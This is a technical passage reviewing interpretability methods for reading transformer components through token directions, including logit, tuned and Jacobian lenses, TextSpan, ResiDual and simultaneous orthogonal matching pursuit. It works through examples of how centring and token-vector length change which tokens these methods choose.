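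However, their ablations suggest some caution about removing only the leading directions. In the same setting, removing only the directions with the largest singular values lowered the score to 47.53, while removing only those with the smallest raised it to 53.19. Each filter discards half of all dimensions, so the result shows that the leading half contains a lot of useful information alongside token frequency, but not that removing one or two directions would do harm. The benchmark also tests how well vectors compare texts, not how faithfully a token list describes a vector.

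*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) uses a much lighter filter, reading the output vectors of MLP channels with 0, 1, 4 or 8 leading directions removed. Each channel has one fixed output vector, which it adds to the stream in an amount that depends on the input. The paper focuses mainly on the channels whose output vector is most strongly aligned with, or opposed to, the direction that activates them. In its 405-million-parameter models, these channels seemed to promote more frequent tokens than other channels did. The median frequency rank of the promoted tokens was 9,249, compared with 11,286 for randomly chosen channels, where rank 1 is the most frequent token. Removing leading directions narrowed the gap, so part of it came from those few directions.

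Removing the first direction left the median vector with at least 99.9 per cent of its length. If a vector keeps 99.9 per cent, the part removed was about 4.5 per cent as long as the original vector. If $\lambda_1$ were twenty times as large as the other singular values, even this small part would contribute almost as much to the logits as the rest of the vector. A direction that a transformer component barely writes to can therefore dominate that component's list.

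Unlike mean subtraction, a spectral filter is the same for every component. It keeps any constant offset that lies outside the removed directions, and it deletes input-dependent variation that lies inside them. This is a problem for components whose function is to adjust the balance between common and rare tokens. When Oh and colleagues reversed the opposed output vectors, the model's predictions shifted towards common tokens, so frequency may be part of what those channels normally control.

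They also found that only about one channel in twelve changed the logits substantially, and that most of these were in the last quarter of the model. Most of the others mainly affect later layers, and no filter on the unembedding can reveal those effects.

### Fitted lenses

Fitted lenses try to account for the later layers. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues applies its learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ to a state from layer $\ell$ before the logit lens:

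$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts the tuned lens's matrix and offset so that its predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The offset stands in for the average of all later updates, so the tuned lens adds a mean rather than subtracting one as centring does.

The systematic bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in the logit lens also concerns averages, so a lens can have no bias in this sense and still be wrong about individual predictions. When the bias is large, part of the change from one layer's list to the next is a predictable correction unrelated to the text. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias.

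A readout of a single component should apply only the matrix $A_\ell$ to the component's output and leave out the offset. The offset represents updates from later layers rather than the component's own output, and including it would add the same token scores to every component in the layer.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts a more basic objection to the tuned lens, from the work that introduced the Jacobian lens. Because the tuned lens learns to predict the final answer, it can use anything in the state that correlates with the answer, whether or not the model uses it. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, it tends to skip that step and show the answer.

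The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, instead measures how the model responds to a small change in a state. *Silent Alarm* (2026) gives its matrix as

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\mathrm{mean}} \left[ \frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}} \right].$$

The derivative is a matrix that describes how a slight change in the layer-$\ell$ state at position $t$ alters the final state at the same or a later position $t'$. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the lens averages it over a calibration corpus to get $J_\ell$. *Silent Alarm* uses 100 prompts for this. *Silent Dissent* (2026) writes the token scores as $U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell x)$. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the scores indicate what the state could lead the model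 to write at some point, rather than predicting the next token.

Applying $J_\ell$ to a head's output could help measure its indirect effects. It gives a first-order estimate of the output's total effect on the final state, including effects through later layers, whereas $u_j \cdot h$ covers only the direct path. But the estimate is averaged over contexts, so effects that differ between contexts can cancel.

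The evidence on whether the Jacobian lens reads more than the logit lens is mixed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on Minerva-7B, using 25 prompts on which the model held back a token. The Jacobian lens found the token on more prompts at every depth, but the margins were small. For example, it found the token on 14 prompts in the first third of the model, against 12 for the logit lens, and on 25 against 21 in the later layers, excluding the last few. Of the 25 prompts, 18 were of a single type.

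An informal replication on GPT-2 had the opposite result. It compared how highly the logit lens and the Jacobian lens ranked the token the model predicted next, using 60 held-out prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the ranks at the remaining layer were practically equal. It also did better on the next few tokens of the text, a test that should have suited the Jacobian lens.

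The implementation was probably correct. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched estimates from directly perturbing the network to within about one part in a million.

For each token, the last step of both lenses adds the same constant to the score on every input, presumably the term $u_j \cdot \beta$. These constants had a correlation of 0.66 with log token frequency. In a follow-up test, subtracting them made both lenses much worse. At layer 0, the logit lens's median rank went from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992.

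The model often predicts common tokens, so a lens can get a good rank by favouring them whatever the state contains. A better rank with the constant therefore does not show that the constant helps either lens read the state. Another variant, which kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in $J_\ell$, is an extreme case. The Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but its top token across all 60 prompts was always one of the same nine, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

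The replication has other limits. It fitted the matrix on 30 sequences and later on 150, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, although increasing the sample to 150 made little difference. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the fit improved the Jacobian lens's early ranks from 8,320 to 408, so the result is sensitive to the unusual states at the start of a text. The larger model tested had only 355 million parameters, and the plain logit lens works unusually well on the GPT-2 family. Above all, the main test scored next-token prediction, which isn't what the Jacobian lens is for. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a successful independent replication of the original core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger model. The GPT-2 result is therefore a reason to check the lens on each new model, but not strong evidence against it in general.

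### Heads that write several things

All of these comparisons concern how well a lens reads one vector. For many outputs of one component, every repair so far has the form $M h_i + b$ with a fixed matrix $M$ and a fixed vector $b$. A spectral filter has $M = P_k$, the Jacobian lens has $M = J_\ell$, and subtracting a reference mean has $b = -\mu_{\text{ref}}$. Averaging the scores then gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_j \cdot (M h_i + b) = u_j \cdot (M\mu + b),$$

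which still depends on the outputs only through $\mu$.

Suppose one head writes "north" with strength 6 on half the inputs and "violin" with strength 6 on the other half, while a second head writes both with strength 3 on every input. If the two token vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, the two heads' outputs have the same mean, with a squared length of 18. The first head's output has a variance of 18, and the second's has none. Any of the repairs gives the two heads identical lists if they are in the same layer and have the same reference mean.

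The same limitation is explicit in the model of Jorgensen and colleagues, which has one direction $f$ for the whole dataset and treats everything else that varies as noise $v_i$. For the first head, the difference between "north" and "violin" would count as noise. A single list suits an MLP channel, whose outputs all lie along one fixed vector, much better than an attention head, whose outputs can span 64 or 128 dimensions.

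Reading each input separately would distinguish the two heads, but it produces one list per input, and someone still has to combine the lists. Even for one vector, a ranking scores each token without regard to the tokens above it, so near-duplicates can fill the top places. Three of the six tokens in the filtered Mistral list were versions of "hidden", and two more were "activation" and "activ".

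## Building a set of token directions that explains the output

A head that writes "north" on some inputs and "violin" on others needs at least two directions to describe it. A basis-based readout looks for a small set of directions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and approximates every output of the head as a weighted sum of them:

$$h_i \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_{ik}\, a_k.$$

The directions are the same for the whole dataset, and only the weights $w_{ik}$ change from input to input. If each direction has a name, the names list what the head can write and the weights give the mixture on each input. Two heads could get the same two names but have different weights. For example, one could alternate between the two words, with weights (6, 0) and (0, 6), while the other always writes both, with weights (3, 3).

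To compare sets of directions, one needs to measure how much of the output they reproduce. The span of a set $T$ consists of all the weighted sums of its directions, and $\mathrm{Proj}_T$ maps a vector to the closest point in that span. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, define the variance explained by $T$ as

$$V(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\mathrm{Proj}_T(h_i - \mu)\|^2.$$

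Dividing this by the total variance gives the share explained. No set of $m$ directions explains a larger share than the first $m$ principal components, but principal components have no labels. Basis-based readouts therefore choose directions from a dictionary, a fixed collection of labelled candidate vectors called atoms. For a language model, the obvious dictionary is $U$, although a set of token directions usually explains less variance than the same number of principal components.

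Finding the best set of atoms is also harder. With 3,498 candidates, there are about four quadrillion ways to choose five, too many to try. In practice, the algorithms are greedy. They pick the atom that scores best, account for what it explains, and then pick the next.

### TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues wanted to label the attention heads of CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in a shared space. Training moves the vector of an image towards the vector of its caption. The image encoder is a transformer, so its output is again a sum over components, and each head's contribution can be mapped into the shared space. The text encoder turns any piece of text into a direction in that space, and the text serves as the direction's label. The main dictionary of directions came from 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT.

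Their algorithm, TextSpan, builds a set of $m$ descriptions for one head:

1. Project the vector of every description onto the span of the head's outputs, which keeps only the part that the head could write.
2. Compute the inner product of each description with each output, and take the variance of these products over the images.
3. Add the description with the highest variance to the set.
4. Subtract from every output its projection onto the chosen description's vector.
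5. Subtract from every description its projection onto the same vector.
6. Go back to step 2 until the set has $m$ descriptions.

The four outputs (7, 3), (3, −1), (5.5, 0.5) and (4.5, 1.5) show how this differs from averaging. Their inner products have a variance of 2.125 with the token vector (1, 0) and 4 with the token vector $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. TextSpan therefore picks the second token first, although the first token has the higher average logit. Step 5 then removes the part of (1, 0) that lies along the chosen direction, which leaves (0.5, −0.5). Adding this second direction explains the remaining 6 per cent of the variance. The direction is still labelled with the name of the original token, so every label after the first refers only to the part of its token's vector that the earlier directions don't cover.

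On a large CLIP model, Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers, which account for most of the direct effect on the result. Some of the sets have an obvious theme:

| Head | First three descriptions | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | shapes |
| Layer 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V", then F and D | letters |
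| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" | counting |

Other sets are harder to interpret. The one for head 10 in layer 20 begins with "A bowl", "A bottle" and "Nostalgic pathways". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may have no coherent role or may make sense only in combination, or that the dictionary may lack the right descriptions. They asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours and letters, so the dictionary could make those themes easier to find than others.

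Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, checked how often a head's set of descriptions has a theme. They ran TextSpan on six CLIP models, used ChatGPT to propose a common property for most of the heads, and judged by hand whether the descriptions fitted it. The share of heads with at least three fitting descriptions ranged from 14.5 to 56.2 per cent. They conclude that larger models are easier to interpret. The difference is large among the OpenCLIP models, but among the OpenAI models the large one scored 45.3 per cent and one of the small ones 43.7 per cent. A set of descriptions can explain a lot of variance without having a theme, because $V(T)$ doesn't measure whether the descriptions share one.

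### How much the descriptions reproduce

To test whether the descriptions capture what matters for classification, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's output with its projection onto that head's set of descriptions. They also replaced the outputs of the MLPs and the earlier attention layers with their means. With 60 descriptions per head, the model classified 72.77 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.25 per cent for the intact model. Replacing only the MLP outputs with their means lowers accuracy to 74.12 per cent, so part of the loss is not due to the descriptions.

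However, 60 descriptions is a lot for these heads, because each head mixes vectors with 64 entries and so its outputs span little more than 64 dimensions. A random 60-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space reproduces 60/64 of the variance on average, or about 94 per cent. Since step 1 moves every description into the head's span, even 60 poorly chosen descriptions would probably reproduce most of the output.

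Smaller sets are therefore a better test of the labels. Gandelsman and colleagues tried sizes from 10 to 60, and at every size the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than the most common English words or random vectors. A larger dictionary of 28,767 descriptions, written for the ImageNet classes, reached higher accuracy with fewer descriptions per head. With 60 per head, the two dictionaries gave similar results, as expected when the sets nearly fill the available space.

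### Principal components of attention heads

In practice, TextSpan might only be naming a head's first principal component. To investigate this, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, ran 80,000 ImageNet images through five vision transformers and computed the principal components of every head. The first component explained about 50 per cent of a head's variance in the early layers, but only around 10 per cent in the late layers, where Gandelsman and colleagues used TextSpan.

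They then compared the labels directly by choosing five descriptions for each late head of a large CLIP model with TextSpan and five with a related algorithm that used only the first principal component. For the letter head, the two sets were almost the same. Their similarity was nearly five standard deviations from the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole dictionary. For head 8 in layer 20, the two sets differed substantially but shared some general meaning. The descriptions themselves are more reliable evidence than the score, which uses the absolute difference from the average and so would also count unusually dissimilar sets as agreeing. The first component seems enough to label some heads, while the role of others seems to be spread over several components.

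The number of directions can also exaggerate how many properties vary. Points on a circle differ only in their angle, but reproducing them takes two directions. Something similar seems to happen in the later layers of these models. The number of principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of a head's variance kept growing with depth, but an estimate of dimension that allows for curved surfaces rose in the first half of the network and then fell towards the end. A long list of descriptions may therefore come from one property that the head represents along a curve.

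Principal components also depend on the dataset. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), compares the components found on ImageNet with those found on 13 other image datasets. In the first layers, the components were almost always nearly identical. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per dataset stood out. Labels for a late head should therefore come with the name of the dataset.

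ResiDual, the method that gives the 2024 paper its name, uses principal components to adapt a model to a new task. It replaces each component's output $h$ with

$$\Phi^\top \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\, \Phi\, (h - \mu),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the principal components and $\lambda$ contains one learned weight for each of them. A large weight amplifies a principal component and a weight of zero removes it. Maiorca gives results for ten classification datasets. On a large CLIP model, a version that adjusted only the heads, keeping enough principal components to explain 90 per cent of their variance, had an average accuracy of 91 per cent with about 13,200 weights. A learned linear map applied to the model's final output had the same average but needed 590,000.

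On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in street photographs, full ResiDual reached 86 per cent and the linear map 75 per cent. Maiorca suggests that individual heads contain information about the digits that is lost when the model adds up all the components. The weights were trained on labelled images, so the result is evidence that the principal components contain useful information, but not that the original model uses it.

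### Matching pursuit

TextSpan is closely related to matching pursuit, a signal processing algorithm that Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993. Matching pursuit approximates one vector $x$ using unit-length atoms. It starts with the residual $r = x$, finds the atom $a$ with the largest absolute inner product $|a \cdot r|$, subtracts $(a \cdot r)\,a$ from the residual, and repeats.

The plain version can be slow when the atoms aren't perpendicular. With $x = (1, 2)$ and the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the second atom has the larger inner product with $x$, 2.12, and subtracting the component along it leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Subtracting the component along the first atom then leaves $(0, 0.5)$, which again has a component along the second atom, so the algorithm has to use that atom again. The residual halves with every further pair of steps and never reaches zero, even though the two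 atoms can reproduce $x$ exactly.

Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by recomputing the weights of all the chosen atoms after each pick, using least squares to minimize the squared length of the residual. In the example, it gets the exact answer after two picks, with weights of −1 and 2.83. The weight on $(1, 0)$ is negative because it corrects for the other atom, which on its own would go too far in that direction. It doesn't mean that $x$ points away from $(1, 0)$, since their inner product is 1.

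Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, or SOMP, extends this to many vectors that have to share the same atoms. Basile and colleagues use it in *Head Pursuit*, with the rows of $U$ as atoms and a head's outputs as the rows of $H$. The residual matrix $R$ starts out equal to $H$, and the set $S$ of chosen tokens starts out empty. Each iteration has three steps:

1. For every token $j$, add up the absolute inner products with the current residuals, $\sum_i |u_j \cdot r_i|$, and add the token with the highest sum to $S$.
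2. Find the weights $W$ that minimise $\|H - W U_S\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared errors, where $U_S$ contains the rows of $U$ for the tokens in $S$.
3. Set the new residual to $R = H - W U_S$.

Every input has its own row of weights, but all inputs share the tokens in $S$. (The pseudocode in *Head Pursuit* contains a slip in step 2, where it leaves the newest token out of the fit. Taken literally, it would choose every token twice. The formulas in the main text are correct, and Maiorca's thesis corrects the pseudocode.)

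Step 1 uses absolute values, so opposite signs don't cancel. The head that alternately adds and subtracts 3 times "he" gives that token an average absolute score of 3, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.

In an appendix to ResiDual, Basile and colleagues prove that TextSpan and SOMP choose the same atoms if they use the same dictionary and selection rule. TextSpan removes each chosen direction from the remaining atoms and SOMP doesn't, but the scores are the same. The residuals are perpendicular to every direction chosen so far, so the part of an atom that TextSpan removes has zero inner product with them.

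As published, though, the two methods differ in both respects. TextSpan selects directions by variance and SOMP by absolute size, so a constant offset in the outputs can affect SOMP's choices, unless the outputs are centred, but not TextSpan's. TextSpan also projects the dictionary onto the head's span first, which SOMP doesn't. In Mistral-7B, one of the models in *Head Pursuit*, a head's outputs span at most 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a randomly oriented token vector would have only about 3 per cent of its squared length in that subspace. Without the projection, a set of tokens will typically reproduce much less of the output, so the shares explained by the two methods aren't comparable.

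### Why near-duplicates drop out

Subtracting what the chosen atoms explain removes most of the near-duplicates, such as "hidden" and "Hidden", that fill the top of a plain ranking. Suppose a method with unit-length atoms has chosen $a$, and another atom $b$ has a cosine of $\rho$ with it. Then

$$b = \rho\, a + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; b_\perp,$$

where $b_\perp$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $a$. Every residual is also perpendicular to $a$, so

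$$b \cdot r_i = \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; (b_\perp \cdot r_i).$$

This step keeps only the part of $b$ that is orthogonal to $a$. If the cosine between them is 0.95, that part has 31 per cent of $b$'s original length. If the cosine is 0.3, which is closer to what one might expect for two related words, it has 95 per cent. The step therefore greatly shortens near-copies but hardly affects tokens that are only related in topic.

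For example, suppose a head writes 6 times the "hidden" direction plus 2 times the "layer" direction, and "Hidden" has a cosine of 0.95 with "hidden" and is perpendicular to "layer". The logits are 6 for "hidden", 5.7 for "Hidden" and 2 for "layer". Picking "hidden" first leaves a residual of 2 times "layer", so "Hidden" now scores 0 and "layer" is picked next.

A near-duplicate can still be selected if the head treats the two tokens differently, for example by writing "hidden" in the middle of sentences and "Hidden" at the start. The residuals then contain the difference between the two vectors. Even so, SOMP and TextSpan are somewhat biased against such tokens. Adding $b$ increases the reproduced squared length by $\sum_i (b_\perp \cdot r_i)^2$, which doesn't depend on $\rho$ once the direction $b_\perp$ is given. The selection scores do depend on $\rho$, because neither method rescales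 what is left of an atom to full length. Both methods may therefore pass over a token that would have improved the fit more than the one they choose.

### Is the logit lens one step of matching pursuit?

Basile and colleagues present SOMP as a generalisation of the logit lens. They describe the lens as equivalent to a single step of matching pursuit on one example, and Maiorca repeats the claim in his thesis. Both methods start by computing the inner product of every row of $U$ with a vector $h$, but they agree on the top token only under certain conditions.

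Matching pursuit normally uses atoms of equal length, because then the atom with the largest inner product reproduces the most of $h$. Token vectors differ in length, so the token with the highest logit may not be the best match. A long token vector with a cosine of 0.3 can have a higher logit than a shorter one with a cosine of 0.5, even though it reproduces only 9 per cent of the squared length of $h$, compared with 25 per cent for the shorter one. As written, the algorithm in *Head Pursuit* doesn't rescale the rows of $U$ to equal length. Its scores therefore match the logits in size, but the token it picks may not give the best single approximation.

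Matching pursuit and the logit lens also treat sign differently. If one token has a logit of −7 and the highest positive logit is 5, matching pursuit picks the token at −7, while the logit lens puts it at the bottom of the list. The two methods agree on the top token if the largest logit in absolute value is positive, or if one ranks the lens's scores by absolute value.

The logit lens usually includes the model's last normalisation. When both methods use the adjusted $U$, this can change the top token only if the normalisation has an offset, such as $\beta$ in GPT-2.

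Even when all these conditions hold, the logit lens and matching pursuit are equivalent only for the first token. The lens ranks all tokens against the same vector, while matching pursuit picks each later token to match what the earlier ones left unexplained. The lens's top five tokens are therefore the five best candidates for matching pursuit's first step, and may differ from the tokens it picks over five steps.

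For a whole dataset, SOMP's first pick is the token with the highest average absolute logit, if we again ignore normalisation. When no token's logit changes sign across the dataset and the average with the largest absolute value is positive, this token also tops the averaged logit lens. In that case, SOMP adds to the averaged list only through its later picks.

### Scoring a head for a concept

The same algorithm can measure how well a head matches a concept that the researcher chooses in advance. Basile and colleagues start with a list of words, such as the names of countries, and keep only the corresponding rows of $U$. They run SOMP on this small dictionary, usually for 50 iterations, and record the share of the head's output that the chosen tokens reproduce:

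$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\|H - W U_S\|_F^2}{\|H\|_F^2}.$$

They describe this as the fraction of variance explained, which is accurate only if the outputs are centred; otherwise it is a share of the energy. They rank all the model's heads by this score, then change the top-ranked ones to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The score is a proportion, so it doesn't depend on how strongly the head writes. A head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream can get a high score if what it adds lies in the span of the country-name directions. To tell whether a head has much direct effect, one also needs to look at its energy.

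A score also needs a baseline, because any set of directions reproduces something. Take a random 50-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream, with perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_{50}$. For any output $h$, no direction in space is special, so the average of $(q_k \cdot h)^2$ is $\|h\|^2/4096$. Adding up the 50 terms gives an expected share of

$$\frac{50}{4096} \approx 1.2\%.$$

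This holds for each output separately, so it holds for the whole dataset. A head that scores 2 per cent for countries is therefore not far above chance, even before accounting for SOMP's selection of tokens.

That choice raises the baseline. SOMP uses every token in a list of exactly 50, but from a list of 1,000 it picks the 50 that happen to fit best. The size of this advantage depends on the head. Suppose the candidates are 1,000 random directions. If all of a head's outputs lie along one line, the best candidate reproduces roughly twelve times as much of the output as an average one, and the 50 chosen ones together reproduce about 6 or 7 per cent. If the outputs are spread evenly over 128 dimensions, the candidates differ much less from each other, and 50 picks reproduce only about 1.5 per cent. Two heads that have nothing to do with countries can therefore get quite different scores.

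The baseline also depends on the length of the list. A list of ten colour tokens provides at most ten directions, so its chance level is 10/4096, or about 0.24 per cent. Comparing raw scores for colours and countries therefore requires correcting for list length. This matters less when ranking heads for one concept, because the list is the same for every head.

Projecting the tokens onto the head's span first, as TextSpan does, would raise the baseline much further. In a head with 128 dimensions, 50 random directions would reproduce 50/128, or 39 per cent, on average.

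Real token vectors aren't random either. In GPT-2 small, for example, they share a common direction, and a head that writes along it could score higher on almost any list. The safest baseline is therefore probably to run SOMP on many lists of unrelated words, with the same number of tokens and similar frequencies, and see how often they match the concept's score. The first 50 principal components of the head's outputs would give an upper limit, at least if both calculations centre the data the same way. *Head Pursuit* compares the effect of changing the selected heads with that of changing random ones. This is a useful test of the ranking, but it doesn't establish how high a score has to be to be meaningful.

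The word list can also introduce errors. Many words consist of several tokens, some of which may be fragments or single letters that occur in many unrelated words. When Basile and colleagues looked for heads related to sentiment in Gemma3-12B, they kept only words that form a single token. Otherwise, SOMP could have selected heads that specialise in writing individual letters and are unrelated to sentiment.

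## How centring and vector length change the chosen tokens

Basis-based methods try to reproduce a head's outputs, which contain the mean $\mu$ as well as the deviations from it. If $P$ projects onto the span of the chosen tokens, the energy they reproduce splits in the usual way:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|P h_i\|^2 = \|P\mu\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|P\delta_i\|^2.$$

Let $m$ be the mean's share of the total energy, $r_\mu$ the share of the mean's squared length that the tokens reproduce, and $r_\delta$ the share of the variance they explain. Dividing by the energy gives

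$$\text{share of energy reproduced} = m\,r_\mu + (1-m)\,r_\delta.$$

A score computed on uncentred outputs is therefore a weighted average of how well the tokens describe the mean and how well they describe the variation. If the mean holds 90 per cent of the energy, tokens that reproduce only the mean score 90 per cent, and tokens that reproduce only the variation score 10 per cent. Subtracting $\mu$ first leaves only $r_\delta$. Like an intercept in a linear regression, this accounts for the constant part before any token is chosen.

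Gandelsman and colleagues don't need centring to rank candidates in TextSpan, because a constant offset doesn't change the variance. But the SOMP algorithm printed in *Head Pursuit* starts from the raw outputs, so the mean affects both the selection and the fit.

Basile and colleagues state in the conference version's checklist that the experiments can be reproduced from the paper and that the supplement contains the code. The code may well centre the outputs first, but the printed algorithm does not, so its concept score is a share of the energy, not of the variance.

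### An example with four outputs

Suppose a head produces the outputs (4, 2, 0), (4, −2, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1). Their mean is (4, 0, 0), and their deviations are (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The energy is 18.5, of which 16 comes from the mean and 2.5 from the variance, so $m$ is 86.5 per cent.

The dictionary has four tokens with vectors of length 1:

- $a = (1, 0, 0)$, which points along the mean
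- $a' = (0.96, 0.28, 0)$, a near-duplicate of $a$
- $b = (0, 1, 0)$, the direction in which the outputs vary most
- $c = (0, 0, 1)$, the direction of the remaining variation

The mean logits are 4 for $a$, 3.84 for $a'$, and 0 for both $b$ and $c$. The top two tokens of the averaged logit lens are therefore $a$ and $a'$, which don't show that the head's output changes.

Uncentred SOMP first adds up each token's absolute inner products with the four outputs. The sums are 16 for $a$, 15.36 for $a'$, 4 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, so it picks $a$, which also ranks first in the averaged list. The fit gives $a$ a weight of 4 on every output, leaving the deviations from the mean as residuals. The sum for $a'$ then falls to 1.12, because only its second entry still contributes, and SOMP picks $b$ and then $c$. The first token reproduces 86.5 per cent of the energy, the first two 97.3 per cent and all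 three 100 per cent.

Centred SOMP starts from the deviations, so the sum for $a$ is 0 from the start. The method picks $b$ first, which explains 80 per cent of the variance, and then $c$, which brings the total to 100 per cent. TextSpan makes the same two choices. The variances of the inner products are 2 for $b$, 0.5 for $c$, 0.16 for $a'$ and 0 for $a$.

In this example, uncentred SOMP also finds the variation, but one pick later. Centring affects concept scores more. For a concept whose list contains only $a$, the head scores 86.5 per cent uncentred, which makes it look highly specialised, but 0 centred. For a list containing $b$ and $c$, it scores 13.5 per cent uncentred and 100 per cent centred. The two versions would therefore give opposite answers about which concept the head represents.

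A third version is easy to produce by accident. Many statistical packages define explained variance as one minus the ratio of squared error to variance around the mean. If one fits uncentred outputs but divides by their variance, a list containing only $b$ leaves an average squared error of 16.5 against a variance of 2.5, giving a score of −5.6. The negative score would reveal the mistake here, but with a smaller mean the score could be a plausible number between 0 and 1.

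### How the mean takes up picks

SOMP's selection rule favours the mean more strongly than the energy split suggests. If the constant 4 in the example is replaced with a smaller constant $k$, $a$ alone reproduces an energy of $k^2$ and $b$ alone reproduces 2, so $b$ is the better first choice until $k$ reaches 1.41. But uncentred SOMP selects by the sum of absolute inner products, which is $4k$ for $a$ and 4 for $b$, so it picks $a$ once $k$ exceeds 1. At $k = 1.2$, it picks $a$, which reproduces 37 per cent of the energy, over $b$, which would reproduce 51 per cent.

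This happens because, among sets of numbers with the same average square, a constant set has the largest average absolute value. A token that the head writes steadily can therefore score higher than one it writes strongly on only a few inputs, even if the second token reproduces more of the head's output. Centring removes the constant part but not the advantage of steady contributions, so SOMP and TextSpan can still choose different tokens on centred data.

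In real models, $\mu$ also needn't lie along any single token vector, so uncentred SOMP may use several picks to approximate it. Basile and colleagues list five tokens for each of their example specialised heads, so two or three picks used for the mean would take up much of the list. This is fine if one wants to describe the mean, but a plain list doesn't distinguish these tokens from the ones that describe variation.

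The weights do distinguish them. For a fixed set of tokens, fitting the centred outputs gives the same weights as fitting the uncentred ones, except that each token's average weight is subtracted. This follows because least squares is linear: the weights for $h_i$ are the weights for $\mu$ plus the weights for $\delta_i$. In the example, the uncentred fit gives these weights:

| Output | Weight of $a$ | Weight of $b$ | Weight of $c$ |
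|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (4, −2, 0) | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 0, −1) | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The weight of $a$ never changes, and the weights of $b$ and $c$ average zero. The table therefore shows that $a$ describes the mean and the other two describe the variation, which is not clear from the list "$a$, $b$, $c$" alone, because a head that alternates between three words would give the same kind of list. Centring thus affects which tokens SOMP chooses and how it scores them, but loses no information about the weights if one also reports their averages.

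TextSpan has the opposite problem. It chooses directions by variance, but reconstructs the outputs by projecting them onto those directions without centring them first. In the example, $b$ and $c$ explain all of the variance, but the reconstructed outputs are (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), without the constant 4. Replacing the head's output with this reconstruction would therefore change the model's behaviour regardless of how good the labels are. When Gandelsman and colleagues used 60 descriptions per head, the span probably contained most of the mean. With 10 descriptions, some of the lost accuracy could come from a missing mean. Using $\mu + \mathrm{Proj}_T(h_i - \mu)$ as the replacement would preserve the mean.

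"Centring" can also mean LayerNorm's subtraction of a vector's average entry from each of its entries. This removes one fixed direction from each output but doesn't remove $\mu$. If a paper mentions only "centred activations", the phrase may refer to either operation.

### One long token vector

We now add a fifth token, $f = (1.2, 0, 1.6)$, whose vector has length 2 and points partly along the mean and partly along $c$. Its mean logit is 4.8, so it ranks first in the averaged logit lens. It also ranks first in uncentred SOMP if the atoms keep their original lengths, with a sum of 19.2 against 16 for $a$.

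Token $f$ is a poor first choice because it reproduces only 32.9 per cent of the energy, whereas $a$ reproduces 86.5 per cent. SOMP must still pick $a$ next, and then $b$. These three tokens reproduce all the energy, so $c$ never appears in the list.

The final weights of $f$ are 0, 0, 0.625 and −0.625. SOMP selected $f$ mainly because it overlaps with the mean, but once $a$ is in the set, $f$ describes only the variation that $c$ would have described.

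Centring doesn't solve this problem. For TextSpan, the variance is 2 for $b$, 1.28 for $f$ and 0.5 for $c$, so it picks $b$ first and then $f$ instead of $c$. Together, $b$ and $f$ explain 92.8 per cent of the variance, less than the 100 per cent that $b$ and $c$ explain. TextSpan's third pick is $a$, with a remaining variance of 0.115 against 0.065 for $c$. It picks $a$ even though the head's output doesn't vary along $a$, whose logit is 4 on every input. The only reason is that $a$ helps to cancel the part of $f$ that points along the mean. Centred SOMP makes the same three picks.

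The remedy is to divide every atom by its length before selection. The sum for $f$ in uncentred SOMP then falls to 9.6, and its variance in TextSpan falls to 0.32. All the methods go back to the tokens they chose before $f$ was available:

| Method | Without $f$ | With $f$ at length 2 | With $f$ at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logit lens, top two | $a$, $a'$ | $f$, $a$ | $a$, $a'$ |
| SOMP, uncentred | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $f$, $a$, $b$ | $a$, $b$, $c$ |
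| SOMP, centred | $b$, $c$ | $b$, $f$, $a$ | $b$, $c$ |
| TextSpan | $b$, $c$ | $b$, $f$, $a$ | $b$, $c$ |

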